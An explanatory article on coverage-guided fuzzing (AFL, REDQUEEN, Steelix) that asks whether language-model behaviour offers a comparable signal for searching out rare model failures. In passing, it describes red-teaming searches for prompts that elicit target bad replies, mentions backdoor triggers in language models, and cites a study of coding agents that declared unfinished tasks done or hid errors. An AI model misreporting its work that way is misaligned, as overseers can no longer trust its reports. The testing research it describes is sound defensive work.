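# Why code coverage guides software fuzzing, and whether language-model behavior offers a comparable signal

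## Coverage-guided fuzzing and the search for model failures

Fuzzing tests software by running it on a large number of generated inputs and seeing which ones make it fail. Around 1990, the programs that do this, called fuzzers, produced random data, and some still do. The most widely used fuzzers today are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the tested program's code each input reaches, and when an input reaches a part that no earlier input reached, they keep that input and make new ones from it.

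Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, pose a similar testing problem. A model replies acceptably to almost everything people type but occasionally gives a bad reply, and its developers want to find the bad replies before release. Several research groups have built fuzzers that vary prompts and check the replies. Code coverage has no obvious equivalent in these models, and whether something in their behavior could replace it depends on what coverage does for a fuzzer.

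### The fuzzing loop

A program consists of blocks of code, each of which runs straight through from start to finish, and jumps that lead from one block to the next. At a branch, a condition, such as whether the input file begins with a "b", determines which jump the program takes. Each input therefore sends the program along a route through its blocks. Fuzzers add small pieces of code to the program, called instrumentation, to record the jumps, or edges, on that route. The set of edges a run takes is its edge coverage, also known as branch coverage. Edges carry more information than blocks. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, part of the documentation of a popular open-source fuzzer, gives an example in which one run visits blocks A, B, C, D, E and another visits A, B, D, C, E. Both runs visit the same blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D.

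The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook with code that readers can run, has a toy program that checks a piece of text one character at a time. In outline:

```
1  if the first character is "b":
2      if the second character is "a":
3          if the third character is "d":
4              if the fourth character is "!":
5                  crash
```

Text that starts with "bad!" crashes it and nothing else does. Suppose the tester has a single input to start from, the word "good", which fails the check on line 1. A coverage-guided fuzzer then goes round a loop:

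1. Pick an input from the corpus, which is the collection of inputs the fuzzer has kept so far.
2. Make a few small random changes to it. Each change is a mutation.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run took a branch that no earlier run took, add the new input to the corpus. If it did not, throw the input away.
5. Go back to step 1.

In the textbook's version, a mutation deletes a character, inserts one, or flips a single bit of one. After 30,000 inputs, the corpus held four entries: "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". Each entry after the first passes one more check than the one before it and is only a few mutations away from it. Two insertions turn "bo" into "baof". The fuzzer can then reach "bad4u" by deleting the "o", flipping one bit of the "f" to make it a "d", and inserting a "4" and a "u".

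The chapter also runs a blind fuzzer, which makes the same kinds of changes but ignores coverage and so never adds anything to its corpus. It also produced "bo" but did not keep it, so it went on altering the word "good" and never passed the second check in 30,000 inputs.

The coverage-guided run did not reach the crash either, since "bad4u" fails on its fourth character. In another run, of only 10,000 inputs, 62 inputs crashed the program, while 6,579 failed the first check, 2,381 the second, 737 the third and 241 the fourth. Fuzzing is random search, so two runs of the same fuzzer can differ this much.

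Fuzzers for real software use a refined version of the same loop. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), on which the textbook bases its code, also trims each input to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behavior unchanged. The manual for LLVM's libFuzzer, which comes with the Clang compiler, includes a log from fuzzing a similar toy program that crashes on "HI!". The fuzzer started with no inputs, reached new code on runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and then triggered the crash.

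### Prompts, replies and log-probability

A language model has a simpler interface than most programs. It is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In a diagram in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

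The software generates a reply by repeated sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply ends. If it draws "all", for example, the next token has a 0.77 probability of being "the" and a 0.17 probability of being "your". The text the user supplies at the start is the prompt. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to a different reply each time.

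Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a stretch of text. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and for "all your" it is 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. These products become tiny over a reply of several hundred tokens, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, and that of "all your" is −2.59. The closer the number is to zero, the more likely the text. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this figure for any reply, including one the model has never produced.

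A fuzzer for language models can use prompts as inputs and mutate them by swapping a word or paraphrasing a sentence. An equivalent of code branches is harder to find, because the network performs nearly the same arithmetic whatever the prompt.

Failure also means something different for programs and language models. A program fails when it crashes, when an error checker added by the compiler reports an error, or when it exceeds a time or memory limit. A language model fails when a person or, more often in automated searches, a second model rates its reply as bad.

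A judge's verdict is weaker evidence of a failure than a crash. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), automated attacks on models typically rely either on automated judges or on a check for the usual wording of a refusal, and such a check will miss a good deal. Judges can do well when told what to look for. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool from the AI company Anthropic that measures how often and how severely a model shows one behavior the researcher specifies, and they report that its results correlate strongly with their own hand labels. That result does not establish how well a judge recognizes a failure that nobody described to it in advance.

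### Which inputs to build on

Most inputs do not make a model fail. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of AI coding assistants in real use, a judge found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished tasks done or hiding errors, in 1.8 percent of 4,788 sessions from one collection and 0.1 percent of 3,627 from another. Many of the failures developers worry about are rarer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion requests.

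When failures are rare, a search that learns only from them learns almost nothing for most of its running time. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a researcher from the AI lab Transluce describes this problem in training one model to search for very rare behaviors in another. The reward for success came too rarely to train on, so the team had to build a smoother score instead.

The search needs some way to rank inputs that have not failed. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) divides fuzzing into three parts: generating inputs, selecting among them by feedback, and scheduling which of the selected ones to vary next. It concludes that language models need new designs for generating inputs, for scheduling, and for monitoring the behavior on which feedback depends. The main difficulty is the feedback. Given a set of prompts that have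 all drawn acceptable replies, can a tester measure something on each run, with little computation and no particular failure in mind, that identifies the prompts whose variations are more likely to end in a failure?

In the toy program, the inputs "good", "bo" and "baof" are all harmless, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have no reason to prefer one to another. The record of which branches each input reached gives a reason. "Bo" and "baof" are stepping stones, meaning inputs that do not yet fail but are closer to unexplored behavior, and that a fuzzer can recognize as such. Recognition matters as well as closeness. Some prompts must be closer to a model's failures than others, more or less by definition, but that doesn't help a search that cannot tell which they are.

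The phrase "stepping stones" has a history in research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that a score for progress toward a goal often fails to reward the stepping stones that lead there. It gives the example of a woven finger trap, where the most direct way to free one's fingers is to pull them apart, which fails. They come free only after one pushes them together, which looks like a move in the wrong direction. The paper's alternative, novelty search, drops the goal from the scoring and keeps whatever behaves in a new way.

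Coverage guidance is closely related to this. In AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, Michal Zalewski, who created AFL, contrasts it with an earlier fuzzer that tried to evolve one input with the greatest possible coverage, whereas AFL "simply selects for cases that do something new". A new branch is an undirected signal because it marks an input as new without anyone specifying which failure to look for. The same signal works for memory errors, endless loops and types of bug the tester has never heard of.

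A directed score measures how close an input comes to a failure, or a place in the code, chosen in advance. The Fuzzing Book compares this with coverage guidance on a maze written as a program, in which each tile is a function and the input is a string of moves. Solving the maze takes 22 correct moves. A fuzzer guided only by coverage tried 20,000 inputs and kept 1,275 of them, but never solved the maze. The directed fuzzer first calculated how many steps each tile was from the exit, then spent more effort on inputs whose tiles were closer on average. Its first version also found no solutions. After a rescaling gave the closest inputs a much larger share of the effort, 649 of the 4,071 inputs it kept were solutions.

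That comparison probably overstates the directed score's advantage, because The Fuzzing Book also says a coverage-only fuzzer should do much better on the maze if it favors rarely taken paths. Lehman and Stanley got the opposite result in another maze, where simulated robots reached the exit in significantly fewer trials under novelty search than when they were scored on getting closer to it. The score was more reliable in The Fuzzing Book's maze, where distances count steps along the actual route, so a lower number always means progress. The robots' maze was designed to be deceptive, and getting nearer to the exit could mean entering a dead end.

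A directed score is readily available for language models. A tester writes down the bad reply, y, and then looks for the prompt x that gives it the highest log-probability, log p(y | x). *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. A second version of its search replaces the exact words with a question about the reply and the answer that would count as success, and a judge model supplies the probability of that answer. Both scores vary smoothly, unlike a pass-or-fail result. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small chance of producing a bad reply, often below 1 percent, and a prompt with a 1 percent chance will pass ten trials in a row about nine times out of ten. Its log-probability for the bad reply can still distinguish it from a prompt with almost no chance, and computing that takes a single pass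 through the network instead of hundreds of sampled replies.

When a search scores prompts by the probability of a target output y, the score may be a poor guide to the chance of the same behavior in other words, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt can also score highly for a trivial reason. If the target is "over the lazy dog", a prompt that asks the model to repeat that phrase does as well as one that begins "The quick brown fox jumps". Li and colleagues had to add a term to their objective that rewards variety so that the search would not settle on one strategy. Somebody also has to supply y, or at least the question for the judge, which is impossible for a failure that nobody has thought of. Searching for such a failure would require a signal that doesn't depend on a specified target.

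## How coverage feedback splits a hard guess into easy ones

Code coverage meets that requirement for ordinary programs. It carries no information about crashes, yet a search that follows it keeps finding them, and the explanation is mostly arithmetic.

### One guess or four

*Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares two short programs that crash on the input "MAZE". One program reads a character at a time and has a separate check for each letter, nested like the checks in the "bad!" program. The other reads all four characters and compares them with "MAZE" in a single step.

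Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from "XXXX". In the program with four checks, it saves "MXXX", "MAXX" and "MAZX" on the way to the crash. Each letter is one byte with 256 possible values, so trying every value in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs. In the program with a single check, "MXXX" takes the same branch as "XXXX", so the fuzzer discards it. Only the complete word takes a different branch, and four bytes have 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 runs a second, 1,024 runs take about a second and 4.3 billion take about 50 days.

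More generally, suppose an input has k pieces to get right, and a random mutation gets any one of them right with probability p. An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average. If all k pieces have to be right in the same run, their probabilities multiply to p^k, and the average wait is 1/p^k runs. If the fuzzer can keep each correct piece while it searches for the next, the average waits add up to k/p runs.

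| What the input must get right | Runs, all at once | Time at 1,000 runs a second | Runs, one piece at a time | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 65,536 | 66 seconds | 512 | half a second |
| 4 bytes | 4.3 billion | 50 days | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 8 bytes | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 million years | 2,048 | 2 seconds |
| 3 pieces, each a one-in-a-million chance | 10^18 | 32 million years | 3 million | 50 minutes |

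Each extra byte multiplies the all-at-once figure by 256 and adds 256 to the other.

Pieces are rarely equally hard to guess. In general, guessing them one at a time takes about 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ runs, and the rarest piece accounts for most of the total. If a program checked the M on its own and then "AZE" together, the fuzzer would need about 256 + 2^24 runs, or 16.8 million, which takes 4.7 hours. Guessing all four letters at once would take 50 days, and guessing each letter separately would take one second.

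The fuzzer also has to change the right part of the input. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that a real input may be a thousand bytes long, with the four that matter somewhere inside it. A mutation that writes a random value in a random place has a 1 in 256,000 chance of getting a given letter right. With feedback, finding the whole word takes about a million runs, or 17 minutes. Without it, the odds against choosing the right places multiply, as the odds against choosing the right values do.

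The k/p figure holds only if each additional correct piece changes something the fuzzer measures, and if that measurement is repeatable. If a program takes a branch because of the time of day or the order in which its threads ran, the fuzzer will keep an input that has made no progress. Faulty measurement causes the same problem. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo et al., 2019) describes a fuzzer whose tracing code had bugs that made its records vary from run to run until the team fixed them.

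The fuzzer must then keep the input and come back to it. The 1/p in the formula counts only runs spent mutating that input, so if a corpus has 1,000 entries that get equal time, each step takes 1,000 times as many runs. Finally, the next mutation must preserve the earlier pieces reasonably often. Suppose an input has twenty pieces right and each mutation has an independent 50% chance of spoiling each one. Only about one mutation in a million would preserve all twenty, and that same mutation would also have to get the twenty-first right.

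### How AFL records a run

AFL's design meets these conditions cheaply. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes it under a warning that the document is out of date, but most later coverage-guided fuzzers inherited at least part of the scheme. At the start of each block of code, AFL inserts the equivalent of three lines:

```
1  here = a random number, fixed when the program was compiled
2  add 1 to map[here XOR previous]
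3  previous = here, shifted right by one bit
```

The map is an array of counters that the program shares with the fuzzer. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so line 2 turns the pair of blocks into the position of one counter.

The shift on line 3 lets the fuzzer tell a jump from block A to block B from a jump in the other direction. Suppose A has the number 12 (1100 in binary) and B has 5 (0101). After A, the program stores 6 (0110), so a jump to B raises counter 0101 XOR 0110 = 0011, which is 3. After B, it stores 2 (0010), so a jump to A raises counter 1100 XOR 0010 = 1110, which is 14. Without the shift, both jumps would raise counter 9, and any block that jumps back to itself would raise counter 0.

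The map has 64 kB, or 65,536 counters of one byte each. Because the block numbers are random, two different jumps sometimes share a counter. According to the documentation, 7 percent of jumps collide in a program with 10,000 branches and 30 percent in one with 50,000. A collision can make the fuzzer miss a new jump, because an earlier jump has already used the same counter. A larger map would have fewer collisions but take longer to read after every run, and this one fits in the processor's fast cache memory.

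AFL also tracks roughly how often a run takes each jump, sorting the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A jump whose count falls in a bucket it has never been in before counts as new behavior. AFL therefore notices when a block runs twice instead of once, but not when a loop goes from 47 rounds to 48.

The buckets can reveal partial progress where branches alone do not. Suppose a loop compares the input with a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The number of rounds equals the number of correct characters, and AFL registers progress at one, two, three and four. The next bucket starts at eight, so the fuzzer must then guess four characters at once, which again takes 2^32 guesses.

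The eight buckets correspond to the eight bits of a byte. After each run, the fuzzer converts the counts to bits and compares them with a record of every bit set by earlier runs, which takes a simple loop and a handful of instructions. If any bit is new, the fuzzer keeps the input. In a typical AFL corpus, only 10 to 30 percent of the inputs were kept for taking a new jump. The rest were kept for changing a count, and in a test on one program, tracking counts helped AFL reach more code than tracking jumps alone.

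Recording whole routes instead of single jumps would give the fuzzer more information but ruin the search. If a program makes 30 checks in a row, and an input can pass or fail each one regardless of the others, there are only 60 individual outcomes but 2^30 possible routes, over a billion. A fuzzer that kept every input with a new route would keep nearly all of them, so being in the corpus would no longer show that an input had made progress. A fuzzer that records jumps checks each one separately against those already seen. After a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E, a run through A, B, C, A, E is new because it jumps from C to A and from A to E. A third run that goes through A, B and C three times before continuing to D and E takes a different route but makes no new jump. AFL would keep it only because some of the jump counts have changed.

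The fuzzer adds new finds to the corpus without replacing the entries they came from, so a mutation that ruins an input wastes one run and loses no progress. Most corpora grow to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. To focus its time, AFL picks a subset, usually five to ten times smaller, that still covers every jump seen so far, preferring short inputs that run quickly. While any entry in this subset has yet to be mutated, AFL skips 99 percent of the entries outside it.

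AFL starts with small mutations that leave almost all of the input unchanged. It flips single bits, adds and subtracts small integers, and tries a few values that often cause trouble, such as the largest integer a variable can hold. It then combines several random changes at once and splices inputs, which means joining parts of two inputs it has kept.

### What the recording costs

Fuzzing depends on trying many inputs, so slow runs limit how many guesses a fuzzer can make. Starting a program is slow because the operating system has to load it and link it to its libraries. AFL does this once, pauses the program at the first instrumented function, and clones the paused copy for each new input. This technique, called a fork server, makes fast programs 1.5 to 2 times faster to test. Another mode feeds many inputs to a single process, which can speed up testing by a factor of five or more.

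The instrumentation slows every run. In *Full-speed Fuzzing*, Nagy and Hicks (2018) measured the slowdown on eight programs. When the compiler inserted AFL's code, runs took 36 percent longer on average. When the fuzzer had only the compiled program, without source code, runs took 518 percent longer with one way of adding the instrumentation and 612 percent longer with another. In an hour of fuzzing with the compiler's instrumentation, AFL spent 92 percent of its time running and tracing inputs, but only about one input in 16,000 increased coverage.

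The fuzzer also spends processor time reading the map. In *RIFF*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021) profiled AFL while it tested libxml2, a library that reads XML files. The fuzzer spent 84 percent of its own processor time sorting counts into buckets, scanning for new ones and clearing the map for the next run. About 99 percent of the counters it read were zero. It ran 67,696 inputs in five seconds, and only two showed anything new.

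Both teams found ways to avoid most of this work. UnTracer, built by Nagy and Hicks, puts an interrupt (an instruction that halts the run) at the start of every block no input has reached. An input that reaches no new block triggers no interrupt and runs at full speed. When an input does trigger one, UnTracer runs it again with full tracing, then removes the interrupts from the blocks it reached. The overhead averaged 0.3 percent over 24 hours. However, *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* points out that the method detects only new blocks, while most fuzzers rely on edges and counts.

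Wang and colleagues kept both the edges and the counts. Their compiler assigns each jump's counter in advance, so most updates take a single instruction, and their fuzzer skips empty parts of the map up to 64 counters at a time. The slowdown from instrumentation fell from 207 percent to 8 percent. The 207 percent is for AFL's compiler instrumentation, for which *Full-speed Fuzzing* reports only 36 percent. Wang and colleagues' figure is probably higher partly because they timed inputs that fuzzers had kept, which tend to get further into a program than the average mutated file.

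With these changes, fuzzers completed 147 percent more runs in a day but covered only 5.6 percent more edges. The small gain makes sense if the remaining branches are thousands or millions of times harder to reach than the ones already taken, because doubling the speed only doubles the number of guesses a fuzzer can make in the same time.

Splitting a hard guess can save far more time than the overhead adds. Even a 612 percent overhead is a fixed factor of about seven, so the one-second search for "MAZE" takes seven seconds, while a blind fuzzer at full speed needs 50 days. In a program with no hard guesses to split, the instrumented fuzzer is slower.

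### A JPEG from the word "hello"

The best-known demonstration of the mechanism on real software is Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only "hello" and had it feed mutated versions to djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images. Djpeg immediately rejected the original file because it started with 0x68 0x65, the codes for "h" and "e".

Within about a millisecond, AFL tried an input whose first byte was 0xff. Djpeg rejected it with the same kind of message as before, but the program had taken a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the input. Mutating it soon produced a second byte of 0xd8, and the error changed to one saying that the file ended too early. These two bytes open every JPEG file. Guessing both at once would take 65,536 tries on average, even with the mutations aimed at the right two positions, while guessing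 them one at a time takes 512.

Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, the fuzzer kept adding the tables and markers that make up a valid file. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced its first image, a blank gray one 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. This image was entry 1,282 in the corpus, made by splicing entries 1,005 and 1,270. Entry 1,005 was itself a splice of two earlier entries, so AFL had built up parts of the format in separate inputs and then combined them. From the blank image it quickly produced a wide variety of others.

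Zalewski had not prepared AFL for the task. He describes the result as an extreme example, not necessarily a practical one, but reports similar success with other programs that read structured input. For example, AFL generated valid scripts for the command interpreter bash and GIF files for a library that decodes them. More practically, a fuzzer can discover a format's less common features, such as progressive JPEGs, without starting from a large collection of sample files.

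The demonstration works because djpeg checks its input in small steps. Zalewski gives an example of code that would defeat AFL, a single string comparison that ends the program unless the input contains the 14-character password "h4ck3d by p1gZ". Guessing the password one character at a time would take 14 × 256 = 3,584 tries, but guessing it all at once would take 256^14, or about 5 × 10^33. For the same reason, he expected AFL to have much less luck inventing PNG images or non-trivial HTML pages from scratch.

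### Showing progress inside a comparison

Checks like this password test are called hard comparisons. They are branches that random inputs almost never take, usually because the processor or a library function compares several bytes at once. "MXXX" has one more letter in common with "MAZE" than "XXXX" does, but edge coverage does not record that progress. Several remedies make the progress visible, and another avoids the need to see it.

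In August 2016, a programmer using the nickname laf-intel announced a compiler extension in the AFL mailing list thread *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The extension rewrites the tested program before fuzzing begins, replacing a four-byte equality check with four nested one-byte checks. This turns the single-check version of the "MAZE" program into the four-check version. Each correct byte now opens a branch, so the fuzzer itself needs no change. The extension also breaks up string comparisons and switch statements, which choose among many cases. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the current version can also split comparisons of fractional numbers into their sign, exponent and leading digits. All of these transformations are off by default in AFL++.

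The extra branches take up room in the map. When Li, Chen and colleagues applied laf-intel's method to the Linux utility `who`, it produced 99,866 instrumented locations, more than AFL's 65,536 counters. Their own tool, Steelix, leaves the program's branches unchanged and reports how many bytes of each comparison match. Four bytes can match or not in 16 ways, but Steelix distinguishes only five levels, from no bytes matched to all four, and counts only unbroken matches that begin at the first or last byte. These levels take up little space and are enough to guide the search. When a mutation raises the level, Steelix records which input byte changed. It then tries all 256 values of each neighboring byte, assuming that the bytes in a comparison are usually adjacent in the input, so it doesn't have to search the whole file.

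The team tested this on LAVA-M, a set of four Linux utilities into which researchers had planted 2,265 bugs, many of them behind comparisons of this kind. In five hours, Steelix found 272 of the bugs and laf-intel's method found 54. A version of AFL that, like Steelix, worked on the compiled program found none. Speed also mattered. On the utility uniq, laf-intel's method found 24 bugs in 32.6 million runs, while Steelix found 7 in 4.5 million.

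A smaller test isolates the effect of a single comparison. One program in the team's collection had a bug in a function that ran only if the input contained the word "encode". When the starting input already reached the function, both AFL and Steelix found the bug in about 8 minutes. When it didn't, Steelix took around 10 minutes, while AFL could hardly find the bug in 3 hours.

Konstantin Serebryany read laf-intel's post and added a simpler form of comparison feedback to libFuzzer, which he called value profiling. At each comparison, the instrumentation counts the bits in which the two values differ and combines that number with part of the comparison's address in the code. Any combination the fuzzer has not seen before counts as new coverage. For a four-byte value, this creates up to 33 levels of feedback instead of two. If 16 of the value's 32 bits are wrong and the fuzzer flips one random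 bit at a time, keeping only the flips that reduce the number of wrong bits, it tries about 108 flips on average before all the bits are right.

How much this helps depends heavily on the program. In the same mailing-list thread, Serebryany described a test on woff2, a library for web fonts, in which libFuzzer's coverage count was 24 after two million runs without value profiling and 173 after 1.1 million runs with it. On the image library libpng, starting from one small valid image, the difference in edge coverage was almost 50 percent after half an hour on ten processors, and he saw smaller but reproducible gains elsewhere. Zalewski built a similar mechanism into AFL, tried it on decoders for JPEG and PNG, and found no improvement over the first several hours. Tracing the comparisons slowed AFL by about 15 percent, and he supposed that the gain was just enough to offset this. The new version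 pulled slightly ahead in some experiments, such as when he started the decoders from a file that was not an image. Both men called their benchmarks "crappy", but the pattern makes sense. A valid image has already passed the hard comparisons near the start of the file, so a fuzzer that begins with one gains less from feedback about them.

REDQUEEN, a fuzzer from Aschermann and colleagues, skips the intermediate steps. Programs often compare parts of their input almost unchanged, so when a check runs, both the value it requires and the value the input supplied are in memory. REDQUEEN reads both and replaces the supplied value in the input with the required one.

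In one of the REDQUEEN paper's examples, a program requires its input to begin with "MAGICHDR", and the fuzzer has the input "TestSeedInput". It runs the program once with a hook on every comparison and finds the bytes of "TestSeed" on one side and those of "MAGICHDR" on the other, both reversed because of how processors store integers. It undoes the reversal, replaces "TestSeed" in the input with "MAGICHDR", and runs "MAGICHDRInput", which passes. This takes a few runs, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 blind guesses or about 2,000 guesses with byte-by-byte feedback. REDQUEEN also tries values one higher and one lower, in case the check was "less than" or "greater than". If the compared value occurs in many places, as a row of zeros would, it first overwrites as much of the input as it can with random bytes without changing the coverage, which leaves few positions to try.

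The tracing run can be 50 times slower than a normal one, but REDQUEEN needs it only once for each input it keeps, and all the mutated copies run at ordinary speed. On LAVA-M it found all but 2 of the 2,265 listed bugs in five hours, along with 337 planted bugs that the set's creators had believed to be unreachable. The method is especially good at finding planted bugs behind hard comparisons, so results on ordinary software are better evidence. In a ten-hour comparison with six other tools, REDQUEEN reached the most code on all eight of the widely used programs tested, which handle compiled code. On two of them, its lead over one rival could have been due to chance. Two of the six tools have no figures for one program. REDQUEEN also found 65 new bugs in real programs and file-system drivers. On the program readelf, copying values produced 76 new corpus entries per minute, compared with about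 9 for AFL's systematic small changes and 10 for its random ones.

### Flags, checksums and hashes

Measuring how close an input comes to passing a check is older than coverage-guided fuzzing. Korel (1990), in *Automated Software Test Data Generation*, assigned each branch a number that falls to zero or below when the program takes that branch. For the condition "y is greater than z", the number is z − y. Researchers later called such a number a branch distance. In Korel's method, the tester chooses a route through the program. The method runs the program on some input, finds the first branch where the run leaves the route, and adjusts the input to lower that branch's number.

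His worked example is a program that finds the smallest and largest of selected elements in a list of 100 numbers. At the start, each element holds its own position number, and the program looks first at element 39 and then at element 51. The chosen route requires that element 51 not be a new maximum. It holds 51 and the maximum so far is 39, so the distance from the required outcome is 12. The search tries raising and lowering each element by 1 in turn. Changing elements 1 to 38 makes no difference, but adding 1 to element 39 reduces the distance to 11. The search then takes a bigger step in the same direction, raising element 39 by 100, and the branch goes the right way. It moves on to the next branch on the route and rejects any change that would undo the branches already settled.

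This score is directed because the tester picks the route. Steelix and value profiling measure much the same thing, but their signal is undirected. They score every comparison the program makes and keep any input that improves on the previous best score for any of them.

A graded score helps only if it changes when the input improves. The survey *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) describes a simple search that moves from an input to a better neighbor. On a plateau, all the neighbors have the same score, so the search has no direction to move in. Plain edge coverage consists almost entirely of plateaus, and a fuzzer crosses each one by luck.

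Some plateaus result from the way the programmer wrote the check. Suppose one line compares an access code with 48,213,077 and stores the yes-or-no answer in a variable, and a later line branches on that variable. The distance at the branch has only two values, so a code that misses by 1 scores the same as one that misses by a million. Researchers in search-based testing call this the flag problem, after the yes-or-no variable, or flag. A tool that grades every comparison can recover the lost information from the line where the program compares the numbers, unless the program has already combined or transformed the values in a way that hides how close they were.

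Guessing one byte at a time doesn't help a fuzzer when a program checks a hash of its input. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number that changes unpredictably when any byte of the input changes. Li, Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that hashes its input and crashes if the result is 666. Even if a fuzzer could see that one byte of the hash was right and kept that input, its next mutation would scramble the whole hash, including the correct byte. With a four-byte hash, every new input has a one in 2^32 chance of matching, whatever input it came from. Steelix therefore does not instrument comparisons of values that functions return.

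Checksums use similar calculations, but a fuzzer can get past them. A checksum is a number, stored in a file, that the program recomputes from the rest of the file to detect damage. PNG images have one in every section. A mutation to the contents makes the stored number wrong, so the program rejects the file and the fuzzer never reaches the code behind the check. But the program computes the correct number and has it in memory when it compares the two. REDQUEEN, by Aschermann and colleagues, uses this in two stages. It first replaces a suspected checksum test with one that always passes and fuzzes the code behind it. When an input looks interesting, it copies the correct checksums into the file, starting with the innermost where one covers another, and reruns the file on the unmodified program. It keeps the input only if the new coverage remains.

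The REDQUEEN paper tests this on a small PNG library in fifteen one-hour runs. kAFL, an older fuzzer from the same team, got almost nowhere on the unmodified library, even with a list of all the special values in the PNG format. It got further only with both that list and a version of the library without the checksum tests. REDQUEEN got as far without the list or the modified library.

REDQUEEN can't do the same for the program that requires a hash of 666. The number 666 is available to copy, but the program compares it with the hash, which appears nowhere in the input, so there is nowhere to copy it. The paper reports similar trouble with compressed data and with values looked up in a table. When a check gives no feedback on partly correct guesses, as may also be the case for a backdoor trigger planted in a language model, the fuzzer must either guess the whole value at once or start from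 an input that already passes.

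## Controlled experiments on what coverage feedback adds

Coverage feedback should help a fuzzer get much further than a blind one, because it can split a difficult guess into parts and find them one at a time. The size of the effect on real programs has to be measured, since some guesses can't be split and recording coverage takes time. Researchers measure it by changing one part of the feedback and keeping the rest of the fuzzer the same.

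### Zalewski's test on GNU patch

GNU patch reads a diff, a list of the differences between two versions of a text, and applies the same changes to a copy of the older version. Zalewski fuzzed it with several kinds of guidance, and AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports his results. In one test, he started from a dummy text file and let AFL go through its corpus once, while the blind fuzzer ran for a comparable number of cycles. In another, he started from a valid diff and removed AFL's random changes, leaving simple ones such as flipping each bit in turn.

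| Guidance | Edges reached from a dummy text file | Highest-coverage file produced | Edges reached from a valid diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting file alone | 163 | none | 717 |
| Blind | 265 | first 4 bytes of a context diff | 1,409 |
| Block coverage | 1,130 | almost-valid RCS diff | 1,649 |
| Edge coverage | 2,070 | context diff with one chunk | 1,734 |
| Edge coverage and hit counts | 2,597 | context diff with four chunks | 2,040 |

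Starting from the dummy file, the blind fuzzer added 102 edges to those the file already reached, and full AFL added 2,434, about 24 times as many. Counting edges favors a fuzzer that selects for them, but selecting for edges also reached more blocks (1,452) than selecting for blocks did (855).

The advantage was much smaller when fuzzing started from the valid diff, where full AFL added 1,323 edges and the blind fuzzer added 692. Zalewski changed both the starting file and the mutations, so the two tests do not isolate the effect of either. Still, the result resembles Serebryany's and Zalewski's experience with comparison feedback, which helped less when the starting file already passed the hard checks.

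Patch is a single target and may be a favorable case, so these results show that feedback can make a large difference but not how large the difference usually is. The table also gives one figure per setting with no spread, so a gap like the one between 2,070 and 2,597 could be partly due to chance. Weak statistics are common in fuzzing research. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviewed 150 papers from leading venues and found "a surprising disregard" of existing guidelines on statistical tests.

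### Keeping what is new or climbing a score

Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Registered Report: Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022), used many more programs and repeated every run. They listed nine design choices in AFL, planned a modified AFL to test each one, and published the plan together with results for two. Their main test set was 25 programs with known bugs on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking service for fuzzers. They ran each fuzzer 20 times on each program, for 23 hours per run. They compared medians and checked the differences with the Mann-Whitney U test, which estimates whether one group of results tends to be higher than another by more than chance.

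FuzzBench gives each fuzzer in such a comparison a single score. For each program, it expresses the fuzzer's median result as a percentage of the best median any fuzzer in the comparison achieved, then averages the percentages. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same experiment. Unmodified AFL scored 83.32 on bugs in one of the two experiments and 74.36 in the other because it had different competitors.

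One experiment compared AFL's rule, which keeps any input that produces new coverage, with a rule that keeps an input only if it raises a total score. That score, taken from the earlier fuzzer VUzzer, sums the logarithms of how many times each block ran and penalizes very long inputs. On bugs, AFL's rule scored 83.32, the total-score rule 70.17, and a hybrid of the two 83.08, so adding the total score to AFL's rule did not help on average.

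Suppose the best input takes 500 edges, and mutating it produces an input that takes only 40, 3 of them new. A fuzzer that maximizes total coverage discards the new input. AFL keeps it, and those 3 edges may lead to a part of the program that the 500-edge input can never reach, since a file cannot be in two formats at once. Zalewski gives this as the reason for adding finds to the corpus without replacing older ones. He also reports that, in his tests on the patch utility, evolving a single input toward the highest coverage did not substantially outperform blind fuzzing.

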